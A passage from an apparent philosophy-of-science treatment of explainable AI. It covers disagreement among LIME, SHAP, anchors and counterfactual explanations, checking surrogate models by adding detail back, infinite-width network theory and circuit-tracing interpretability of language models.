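Critics often complain that local explanations are unstable. Páez regards this as perhaps the most serious problem with local methods, since very similar inputs shouldn't get very different explanations. Some of the instability clearly comes from the method, as when LIME gives a different answer after drawing a new random sample. But it can also come from the model. The second partner's signature raises the filter's output by 1 if the first partner hasn't signed, and lowers it by 1 if the first partner has. These two applications differ in only one feature, yet a correct explanation has to reverse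 the sign of the second signature's effect between them.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers should assess a model and an explanation method together. It cites a 2021 study of chest X-rays in which one method for highlighting image regions gave more repeatable results than any other method on one network but performed differently on another.

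### Explanations with a stated range

Anchors, the method from LIME's developers that produces rules, come with an estimate of where they apply. Suppose a bank explains a refusal with the rule "income below £32,000 and debts above £8,000". If 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants satisfy the rule, the rule's coverage is 20%. If the network refuses 1,900 of those 2,000, its precision is 95%. In symbols, for a rule R and an applicant x₀,

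coverage = P(x satisfies R)

precision = P(x gets the same decision as x₀ | x satisfies R).

Unlike a LIME weight, an anchor comes with conditions that the next applicant can check to see whether it applies to them. Its coverage and precision also show what is lost when a rule is shortened. For the exclusive-or filter, if all four kinds of application are equally common, the rule "both partners have signed" has a precision of 100% but a coverage of only 25%. Dropping the second signature from the rule raises its coverage to 50% but lowers its precision to 50%.

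Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. With 95% precision, any applicant who satisfies the rule might be an exception, and so might every such applicant on any finite list, because a deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny region of their own. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is an imperfect one if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. SHAP values are also informative only if the tree's depth is limited.

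This is a strict standard. A 95% anchor doesn't rule out any particular list of exceptions, but a long list is very unlikely if the applicants are drawn at random from the same population, so the bank can reasonably expect the rule to hold for most of the people who satisfy it next month. The main danger is that the exceptions have something in common. If 80 of the 2,000 applicants are under 21, the rule could be wrong about all of them and still have a precision of 95%.

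A counterfactual explanation can also come with a range, if it is guaranteed to describe the *closest* case with a different decision. Every case closer to the applicant's then gets the same decision as the applicant. For example, being told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough would imply that £44,000 would not. In practice, most programs search for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so the applicant can't draw this conclusion.

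Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model allows useful local explanations of all its decisions only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. They add that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. They recommend supplementing each explanation with further information, such as how stable the model is around the person's case. This information is similar to what the correction terms provide for the pendulum.

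### How often methods disagree

If LIME's explanation depends on its neighbourhood, we should expect it to differ from other methods' explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the first detailed study of how often explanation methods disagree and how people deal with it. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American companies, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. The interviewees cared whether two explanations picked the same top features, ranked them the same way and agreed on whether each feature counted for or against the outcome. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers themselves, which they didn't consider comparable.

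The researchers turned these concerns into measurements and used them to compare six attribution methods on four datasets: two tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the 11 words each ranked highest in the articles held the same position in both rankings. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. When LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP ranked whole regions of a picture, the correlation between their rankings was 0.90. For two other methods, which ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

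Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending. When they had to choose, about a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. In another third, they said one explanation better matched their intuitions. Choosing by intuition is especially worrying because someone who expects a classifier to recognize wolves by their faces would reject the correct explanation, that it relies on snow.

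People often cite this study for finding that 86% of practitioners have no principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. The figure is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of those 12, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no method. The other two participants suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

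More recent work has found other sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies one family of methods and varies how they alter the input to models that detect floods in radar images. Even within a single method, the choice of replacement values can strongly affect the result. The paper also warns that closely matching explanations can all be wrong.

### Why they disagree

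Methods can disagree about a model that nobody finds mysterious. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's score as

0.5 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 2 × years in current job,

and an applicant earns £30,000 and has been in the job for three years. A method that reports slopes gives income 0.5 and job history 2, so job history comes first. A method that sets each feature to zero and records the loss gives income 15 and job history 6, so income comes first. Both are right. Another year in the job would add more points than another thousand pounds, and income supplies 15 of the applicant's 21 points. (If the bank measured income in tens of thousands, its slope would be 5 and even the first method would put income on top.)

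Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalize from cases like this. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model to the black box near one case. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider and how they measure the fit. Some add a little random noise to the features, and others switch features off or scale them all down towards zero. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the methods that add noise recover the weights, while the others recover each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The methods in Krishna's study split the same way. Two that report slopes agreed with each other, and so did two that multiply by the input, but the pairs disagreed with each other.

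Explanations of the exclusive-or filter vary in the same way. For the same application, removing one signature at a time gives each signature a weight of −1, LIME with a width of 1 gives −0.46, and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give 0.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the black box isn't in the class of simple models, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. How badly depends on how far the black box is from the best simple model. For exclusive-or, any weighted sum is off by at least 0.5 for at least one of the four applications. Simple approximations outside machine learning have the same limit, since a straight line can't match a sine curve everywhere.

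They tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. When they replaced supposedly unimportant features with zero, the methods that switch features off or scale them down did best. When they added noise instead, the methods based on noise did best. Researchers looking for the most faithful method therefore have to decide first which changes to the input they care about, and that choice largely determines which method does best.

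Many reported disagreements are therefore not conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking whether two methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then whether they treat missing features the same way. A disagreement counts as evidence only if the methods share these choices. It would then suggest an error in at least one of them, such as too small a sample.

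In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to find regions where the methods agree. They trace disagreement to two sources, one of which is interaction between features. In their example, the model contains the term 3X₁X₂, and X₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. Averaging over X₂ gives X₁ an effect of zero, while keeping X₂ fixed gives an effect of 3X₁ or −3X₁. If we split the cases by the value of X₂, both methods give the same answer in each half. The exclusive-or filter works the same way, because the first signature always lowers the output when the second partner has signed and raises it when the second partner hasn't.

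The other source of disagreement is correlation between features. If a network uses only income, and income varies with postcode, some methods assign postcode no importance because the network ignores it, while others assign it some because it helps predict the network's output. Splitting the cases into regions where the two features are nearly unrelated reduces this disagreement too.

Each region is a stated range of validity, which LIME lacks. But a complicated model may need many regions. A filter that flags applications with an odd number of signatures needs two regions if there are two possible signatures, but 512 if there are ten. Herbinger and colleagues want few regions that are easy to describe, so here they would have to accept some disagreement.

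*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This changes the target to suit the explanation, much as clockmakers limit a pendulum's swing to a few degrees. A bank that is free to choose its network can reasonably prefer one that is easier to explain. But this training doesn't help anyone who has to explain a network already in use, and agreement between two explanation methods is not by itself evidence that either is faithful.

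### Many surrogates for one network

Páez thinks that multiplicity rules out minimalist idealization (which he calls Aristotelian), at least for global surrogates such as small decision trees. A minimalist model has to contain the factors that made the difference, and a given factor either made a difference or it didn't. But the methods for building surrogates produce many equally accurate ones with different features and weights. According to Páez, this is possible because there is "no known ground truth" for the surrogates to match. He concludes that their value must lie in what they help people do.

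His evidence is a remark by Benjamin Letham and colleagues that there may be many equally good interpretable models for the same problem. Letham's team had trained short lists of rules on patients' records to predict strokes, so they were modeling the patients rather than a black box. Many different models can fit a limited set of records equally well because the records don't determine what would happen to other patients. A surrogate, by contrast, imitates a network that has already been trained, and anyone with access to that network can find out what it would predict for any patient.

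*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates these two situations in an experiment. Krishna and colleagues had kept the model fixed and varied the explanation method. The newer study always uses SHAP and compares different models that make the same predictions, and it finds that their attributions still differ. SHAP may still be working correctly, because two networks could make the same predictions for every past applicant even if one relies on income and the other on postcode, and correct explanations of them should then differ.

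Several surrogates can still imitate one fixed network equally well. Suppose two decision trees each match a bank's network on 90% of its yes-or-no decisions about applicants. When the trees disagree about an applicant, exactly one of them matches the network, and we can run the network to see which. The trees make the same number of mistakes, but not all about the same people. They may also get very different results on the elimination test, so equal accuracy doesn't show that there is no fact about which features mattered.

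Páez also mentions that some surrogates may reproduce spurious correlations in the original model. Such a surrogate succeeds as an explanation of that model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from the label in the corner of an X-ray, the surrogate should use the label too.

Even the requirement of a single set of difference-makers is too strong. When two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, Strevens's procedure removes whichever stone we try first and keeps the other. For the same reason, the debts filter had two minimal explanations, one for each partner, and both were true.

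Part of Páez's argument still holds. Developers usually judge a surrogate by its average agreement with the network, a test the postcode tree could pass. We can't justify calling a surrogate chosen this way a minimalist idealization until somebody tests its features.

### Using several explanations together

Sullivan suggests that if LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations each fail as minimalist idealizations, people might still use them together as a multiple-models idealization, much as the US National Weather Service uses three inconsistent models. Each method would then have to meet less demanding rules. Fleisher makes a related argument in the abstract for a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Central New York Humanities Corridor), that treating explanations as idealized models partly alleviates the disagreement problem.

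Sullivan's example from science is chemical bonding. Valence bond models treat a bond as a pair of electrons shared by two neighbouring atoms, which makes it easy to see why the four bonds of methane point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Molecular orbital models spread the electrons over the whole molecule. In the simple valence bond picture of oxygen, all the electrons are paired, which suggests that a magnet won't attract oxygen. The molecular orbital model leaves two electrons unpaired and correctly predicts that liquid oxygen sticks to a magnet.

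Chemists can accept this conflict because they know which model to use for which question, and because a more fundamental theory, quantum mechanics, shows what each model leaves out. Han and colleagues' framework does something similar for attribution methods by identifying the neighbourhood each one describes. For someone wondering about a small pay rise, a method that makes small changes to income is more relevant than one that sets income to zero.

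Scientists also compare several models to find out which results they can trust. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. In the simplest model of predators and prey, for example, a pesticide that kills both leaves more prey for each predator. Ecologists have more reason to believe this result if it also holds in a model that limits how large the prey population can grow.

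The lies do have to be independent, and those of LIME and SHAP are not. Both methods represent the black box as a weighted sum, and both probe it by removing features. For the exclusive-or filter, Shapley values and an equally weighted fit give the same wrong result, that neither signature matters. A 2020 study of deliberate manipulation, which Sullivan cites, also suggests that the two methods are not independent. Its attacks on LIME didn't work against SHAP, but its attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. Sullivan suggests adding counterfactual explanations, which would make it less likely that one attack fools every method. They would also be better to compare with LIME or SHAP in a robustness test, because they don't assume a weighted sum.

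Sullivan acknowledges that nobody has a rule for combining the explanations when they conflict. Averaging them doesn't work. For the exclusive-or filter, removing one signature raises the output by 1 and removing both leaves it unchanged, so the average of −1 and 0, which is −0.5, describes neither effect. The Weather Service can sensibly combine its models because they all predict the same thing, tomorrow's weather, and forecasters can compare past predictions with what happened. Attribution methods often measure different things, so an average of their results may not measure any of those things, even if each result is correct.

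A more promising rule would be to decide which changes to the input matter for the purpose at hand, run the network on a sample of them, and keep the explanation that best predicts the results. Sullivan thinks multiple explanations may be useful only to engineers who audit a model, since having several explanations can confuse and overload other users. An auditor usually has access to the network and so can apply this sampling rule, but a rejected applicant who receives three conflicting explanations usually lacks that access.

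## Checking an idealization by adding detail back

Adding the attraction between molecules back into the ideal gas law hardly changes its prediction for low-density carbon dioxide but changes it a lot for dense carbon dioxide. De-idealization, or adding detail back, can therefore show where a false assumption is harmless. The virial expansion makes this check easy for gases, but many models have no such formula.

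### How much detail physicists restore

Physicists almost never add back every detail they left out. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, an electron orbits a nucleus that stays still. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added the effects of relativity, but he still treated the nucleus as having no internal structure, because nobody had a theory of what was inside it. If only a complete description could justify a model, physicists in the 1920s couldn't have justified Bohr's, and physicists today still couldn't. Another objection, from Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan, is that scientists often start with a simple model and add to it, so they have no fuller description to return to.

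Luo and Chua accept that modellers can't add all the detail back, but deny that the check requires this. On their account, a modeller must show that the model is close to something more realistic in the respects that matter for the model's purpose. The more realistic thing can itself contain idealizations. They describe three ways of showing this closeness.

Intra-model de-idealization stays within one family of models and varies a parameter. The van der Waals equation,

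(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds two constants to the gas law, a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back PV = nRT. For the mole of carbon dioxide that the gas law puts at 50 bar, the equation predicts about 40 bar, close to the answer from the first virial correction. It still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it is accurate enough to reveal where the gas law fails.

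Inter-model de-idealization looks for the same feature in a different family of models. Karl Schwarzschild's model of a black hole is perfectly spherical and contains a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the perfect symmetry produced the singularity, but the equations were too difficult to solve with irregularities added. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used methods that don't assume symmetry, and proved that singularities occur under very general conditions. For the proof, they had to define a singularity differently, as a path through space and time that stops and can't be continued. Luo and Chua consider the two concepts similar enough for the proof to support the original model.

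In measurement de-idealization, scientists compare a model with data and track the remaining discrepancies as they refine it. For example, the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth moves slowly around the Moon's orbit. A first approximation based on Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed speed. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further, and the extra terms accounted for the difference. A single good match proves little, so Luo and Chua ask for discrepancies that keep shrinking under refinement and across different kinds of measurement. Bohr's model eventually failed this test because some discrepancies persisted whatever physicists added.

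All three procedures have rough counterparts for a bank's network. Letting LIME use more features stays within one family of models, and comparing its weights with a counterfactual explanation brings in a second family. Running the network on new applications is a measurement. This is far easier with a network than with the Moon, because Clairaut could not restart the Moon from a different position. But the looser standard leaves a lot to judgment, including which new applications to try.

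### Would a perfect surrogate be the black box?

Páez argues that a simple global surrogate can't be a Galilean idealization, the kind that scientists mean to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody means to remove a surrogate's simplifications. The bank already has the full model and can run it in a fraction of a second, and the surrogate is simpler because people can't follow that model. If someone did restore all the detail, Páez says, the surrogate would turn into the model it was supposed to explain.

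He seems to be right about the purpose, since faster computers don't help a loan officer read a larger tree. But work on tree ensembles shows that the claim about what the surrogate would turn into is true of its behaviour and not of its form. A tree ensemble is a black-box model that combines the votes of many decision trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a proposed tree is correct, but their algorithm solves it for many datasets of practical interest. The resulting tree behaves the same as the ensemble but has a different form, which they report is typically simpler.

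A single tree can also be harder to understand than the ensemble it replaces. Suppose a bank checks five warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least three. This rule is an ensemble of five one-question trees, and a loan officer can learn it in a few seconds. A single tree that reproduces it exactly needs 20 leaves, or end points. With eleven signs and a threshold of six, the single tree needs 924 leaves.

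Páez could reply that he is concerned only with which outputs go with which inputs, and that the exact tree and the vote are identical in that respect. That is fair, but it means that a surrogate can copy the black box's behaviour perfectly without becoming any easier or harder to read than the black box. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes the extreme case. If an explanation describes a case with d yes-or-no features, a tree with 2ᵈ leaves is guaranteed to match the black box on every combination of those features. For 20 features, that is more than a million leaves. According to the paper, someone with access to the black box might as well query it directly.

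None of this rules out de-idealization as a check. Luo and Chua stress that physicists can keep using the simpler model after comparing it with a better one. A bank could likewise grow a large decision tree to test a small one, then show its loan officers only the small one.

### What happens as a surrogate grows

For the bank with five warning signs, we can calculate how well the best tree of each size does. The table assumes that every combination of signs is equally common.

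| Most questions per applicant | Leaves needed | Agreement with the bank's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 6 | 81% |
| 4 | 6 | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% |

The error falls, but not steadily. Allowing a second question doesn't help, because when the first two answers conflict, the tree does no better than chance. A lack of improvement after restoring one detail therefore doesn't show that the remaining signs are irrelevant. The tree with six leaves is also misleading in a way that its 81% agreement doesn't show, because it leaves out two signs that count exactly as much as the other three. When we check a surrogate by enlarging it, we therefore need to see whether the claim we care about, such as "these two signs don't matter", still holds, as well as how much the agreement improves.

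The exclusive-or filter for joint applications makes this especially clear. A weighted sum fitted equally to all four applications gives both signatures a weight of zero. Now let the explanation include one interaction term, the product of the two features. The best fit becomes

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂,

which is exactly right for all four applications. The weights on the signatures have gone from 0 to 1, so the assumption that features don't interact was not harmless. This check takes four runs of the filter and no theory of how the filter works.

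Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, study surrogates that restore interactions more readably. A tree divides the cases into regions, and each region gets its own weighted sum. Two of the four algorithms they compare make a further split only if it reduces the error by at least a chosen fraction. This rule is a de-idealization test built into the software. It has the same weakness as the table, because the algorithm may never make a split that helps only after another split.

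Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) give the most useful published comparison of size and faithfulness for this purpose in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They trained a tree ensemble to predict diabetes risk from the records of only 404 patients. With so few records, an ordinary tree-building method has too little data left after a few splits and starts to overfit. Because a surrogate only has to imitate the ensemble, they could generate artificial patients who resembled the real ones, 1,000 at a time, and collect the ensemble's predictions for them. At every number of nodes they plotted, their trees matched the ensemble on held-out patients better than trees from two older methods did, and the extra predictions greatly reduced overfitting in large trees. So extra detail in a surrogate is reliable only if someone also collects the data to support it.

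Bastani and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary tree-building method on other tasks, and the extra queries helped every time. The gain was large for a prostate cancer dataset with 97 patients, where the match with the ensemble rose from 0.818 to 0.900 out of a maximum of 1. More queries also made the trees more stable. When they ran their method repeatedly on the diabetes ensemble, two trees shared 52% of their corresponding nodes when built with 2,000 samples and 67% when built with 20,000. A biologist who wants to know what an infinite population would do can't get new data this way.

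Sometimes a surrogate needs a different form rather than more of the same detail. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains networks of increasing depth with three kinds of local surrogate. The fidelity of weighted sums dropped sharply as the networks grew more complex, and ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers. A hybrid of a tree and a neural network stayed faithful throughout, though a hybrid is also harder to read. (Some simplified models of a network's internal parts take another route and carry an explicit error term for whatever they leave out.)

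A small remaining error can still matter. *Faithful to What?*, a 2025 paper on the limits of fidelity, describes a weighted sum that imitated a network for predicting medical insurance costs. The weighted sum scored 0.92 for its match with the network but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The part it missed evidently included some of what made the network more accurate.

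### Networks of infinite width

Some theorists idealize neural networks by assuming that each layer contains infinitely many units. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare this assumption with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to gas in an ordinary container.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Each unit adds up many independent random contributions from the layer before, so by the central limit theorem its total follows a bell curve more closely as that layer gets wider. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a bell-curve distribution, which theorists call a Gaussian process. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how theorists can calculate this distribution's properties layer by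 layer without tracking individual weights.

Training becomes simple too. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where f is the network's output and the sum covers every weight θ. It measures how much a small training step on the application x′ would move the output for another application x. In an ordinary network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the standard infinite-width limit, it has one fixed value for each pair of inputs. Theorists can then work out what the trained network will predict without training it, using a well-understood statistical method called kernel regression. They have used this to predict how well such networks do on new data and to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions first.

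Real networks are finite, so the next step is to find out how large the error is. Theorists write the average kernel as

K = K₀ + K₁/n + K₂/n² + …,

where n is the width of the layers and K₀ is the infinite-width answer. The series plays the same role as the virial expansion, with width in place of volume. If the first correction is 10% at a width of 20, it is 1% at a width of 200.

Calculating K₁ takes a lot of algebra. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, simplify it with the diagrams that particle physicists use to keep track of interactions. With the first correction included, their formula closely matched averages over as many as a million randomly initialized networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also prove that for some common types of unit, the correction to the average kernel is zero when both inputs are the same,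 so the infinite-width value is exact at any width, although it still needs correcting when the inputs differ.

This is a nearly textbook case of intra-model de-idealization. The false assumption corresponds to a single parameter, theory predicts the size of the error, and experiments confirm the prediction. Guillen and colleagues also derive the quantities needed to correct the training process, but the experiments tested networks before training, so the agreement is not yet evidence about what a trained network has learned.

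### The limit that stops networks from learning features

A serious defect of the standard limit is that it leaves out feature learning. Networks usually learn features during training, meaning that their hidden units come to respond to useful combinations of inputs, such as the ratio of debt to income.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. Let its output be

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x),

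where wᵢ are the weights going into unit i, aᵢ is the weight coming out, and φ is the function that the unit applies to its total. Because of the factor 1/√n, each unit has only a slight influence on the output, and training moves its weights by an amount of order 1/√n. The combined effect on the output is roughly

n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1.

With 10,000 units, each weight moves by around 0.01 while the output changes by around 1. As the number of units grows, the output can still change as much as the task requires, but each unit barely changes. The network ends up combining the random features it started with.

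*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2021 book on finite-width corrections, concludes that the strict limit is a poor model of deep networks for this reason. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) compares the limit with the ideal gas, because interactions between units disappear just as those between molecules do. But it adds that an infinitely wide network behaves much like one with no hidden layers.

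Whether this makes the idealization bad depends on the question. According to Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) in *Position*, if the kernel theory is useful for real networks, their predictions should stay close to the theory's early in training, and the agreement should improve with width and fade as the features start to change. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared the two sets of predictions on image classifiers in 2019 and found the early agreement. So ignoring feature learning can be harmless when the question is about the first stage of training.

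Setting feature learning to zero is not harmless if we want to know why networks can learn some tasks from so few examples. Suppose that an outcome depends on only two combinations of a thousand inputs. A network that learns features can find those combinations and give them more weight, while a kernel method keeps the features it started with. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on tasks of this kind, and note that the kernel theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. By Strevens's test, feature learning is a difference-maker here, so a model that leaves it out distorts something the explanation should include.

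### Choosing a different limit

Another infinite-width limit keeps feature learning. If we replace the factor 1/√n with 1/n and make the training steps larger to compensate, each unit has to move substantially to change the output. The network is still infinitely wide, and theorists can describe its units as a population instead of one by one. They call this the rich regime and the earlier one the lazy regime.

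The difference also shows up in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by a small number, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by a large number, the weights hardly moved, though the error fell. Both networks had the same width, so a finite network can be lazy too.

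*Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, published in 2020, proposes a way to choose between limits. It splits the change in a network's output during training into several terms and identifies which vanish as the width grows. The fewer terms a limit omits, the better it should approximate a real network. In the paper's experiments, a limit that keeps feature learning matched the reference network more closely than the others. The kernel limit became more accurate when the training steps were small, because the term it omits was then negligible in the real network too. This closely resembles the relevance test for the gas law, where the missing attraction is negligible at low density.

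The comparison with physics also helps explain what went wrong with the first limit. Physicists who take the number of gas molecules to infinity let the volume grow too, so the density stays the same. With a fixed container, they would be describing a different system. Network theorists face the same choice more often, since they can vary width, depth, the amount of data and the size of the training steps. An infinitely wide network with a fixed amount of data can fit every example perfectly, so it can't show how performance improves as networks and datasets grow together. To study that, theorists let both go to infinity and hold their ratio constant.

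Boiling is a different case. Rice argued that the mathematics has a sharp break only for infinitely many particles, but Luo and Chua reply that a large finite number is enough to account for what we observe. The infinite limit in boiling adds a sharpness that real liquids very nearly have, whereas the kernel limit removes something that ordinary networks have in abundance. Adding more units under the same scaling removes even more of it.

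Simon and colleagues report that many theorists now regard practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. They say it would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be had any other way. Defenders of LIME have not offered a comparable condition for the claim that its omissions are harmless.

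The fit is better partly because infinite-width theory has a different target. It describes how networks of a certain kind learn, and mostly describes averages over many weights and cases. Even a perfect version wouldn't explain why a bank's network refused an applicant a loan. Simon and colleagues want their field to be the physics of deep learning. They expect mechanistic interpretability, which studies the parts of particular trained networks, to be its biology.

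## Simplified models of a network's internal mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a network, whereas LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of the bank's network. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as turning a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers can read the value of every unit in a network and change any of them while it runs, which no biologist can do with every molecule in a cell. But a large network has too many units to follow, so these researchers simplify too.

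### How a replacement model works

Most of this research is on language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. MLP layers consist of ordinary units, like those in the bank's network. Many of these units seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than units spreads each concept over many units.

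Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second set of units that are easier to read. They did the work at the AI company Anthropic, on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Their method has six steps:

1. They train millions of new units, which they call features, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Training penalizes both inaccuracy and activity, so only a few features are active at a time. In the largest version for the small model, an average of 88 out of 10 million are active on each word.

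2. They label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. One feature might respond to the word "digital", while another makes the model more likely to name a sport.

3. They substitute the features for the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model.

4. For one particular text, they add back whatever the features missed. If y is the output of an original layer and ŷ is the features' reconstruction of it, the error term is e = y − ŷ, and the layer passes on ŷ + e. They also freeze attention, so that information moves between words exactly as it did in the original run.

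5. They draw a diagram of how the words, features and error terms affect each other and the output. Because attention is frozen, each direct effect is simply the activity of one feature multiplied by a fixed weight. They then delete the parts with the least influence.

6. They test the diagram on the original network, by changing the activity of some features and checking whether the other features and the output respond as the arrows suggest.

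When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the diagram contains several parallel routes. In the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and one of their features is active for sums near 92. Together, the routes single out 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91. The diagram was therefore a good guide to which digit would change, but not to its new value.

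### What the replacement leaves out

Without error terms, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original 18-layer model for 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the agreement is probably higher on easier text. The features' average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Errors in one layer also affect the next and can compound.

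With the error terms added, the replacement's output for that text is exactly the same as the original's. This match is not evidence for the features, because any features would produce it. If none of them were ever active, ŷ would be zero, e would equal y, and the outputs would still match. Unlike the virial expansion, the error term also can't be used to predict an error, because researchers have to run the original network on each text to get e.

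Unlike LIME's explanations, the error term shows how much of a particular case the features fail to explain. Sometimes the features explain almost nothing. In one example, someone asks Haiku for password-stealing software in a message with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refuses. Almost everything in the diagram for the scrambled words is an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

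Freezing attention is closer to an idealization in physics, since it is a deliberately false assumption that makes the effects simple to calculate, but it is sometimes the wrong idealization. Haiku chooses (B) 1945 when asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options. The diagram traces this answer to a feature that is active after the letter B in the question, but leaves out how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. By Strevens's test, attention made a difference here and the researchers shouldn't have distorted it. They accept this, and report many cases in which the limitation makes their diagrams "essentially useless". The frozen patterns are a Galilean idealization, since the researchers hope to remove them by extending the method to attention.

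Researchers have more reason to keep another distortion, in which a step that the network repeats many times may appear only once. This happens because each feature in the cross-layer method can contribute to every later layer. For the puzzle "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a method with separate features for each layer finds a chain of seven steps that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer method puts them all in the first layer. The diagram is much easier to read, but it hides any process by which the network's signals for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the repetition makes no difference to the answer, omitting it is a good minimalist idealization.

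Deleting the less influential parts of a diagram involves a familiar trade-off between simplicity and completeness. In one example involving a made-up acronym, a diagram with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of how fully it accounts for the inputs to its most important nodes. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and to 0.58 with 27.

Interventions only partly confirmed that the diagrams describe the original network. The influence of one feature on another in the diagram had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network. When the researchers disturbed both the network and its error-corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially after several layers. Rice doubts that we can usually separate the accurate parts of an idealized model from the inaccurate ones. The error term is a direct attempt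 to do so, and it works better for the strength of a signal at one layer than for what happens to the signal afterwards.

*Circuit-Tracer* (2025) has since made the method available as an open library, tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction is a more formal way to decide whether a simple algorithm describes a network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Researchers make matching changes inside the algorithm and the network, then check whether the results also match.

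Suppose we think that the bank's network first works out whether an applicant's debts exceed half their income. It then approves the loan if they don't and the income is at least £35,000. Let v be the answer to the question about debts, and take three applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Debts | v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £40,000 | £10,000 | no | approve |
| Ben | £30,000 | £20,000 | yes | refuse |
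| Cem | £30,000 | £5,000 | no | refuse |

The algorithm refuses Ann a loan if we replace her v with Ben's. We run the network on Ann's application and overwrite the units that supposedly carry v with the values they had for Ben. If we are right about those units, the network should refuse her too. But it would also refuse her if the units carried Ben's whole decision and not just v, so we repeat the swap with Cem. His v is the same as Ann's, so the network should still approve her loan. If it refuses, the units carry something else.

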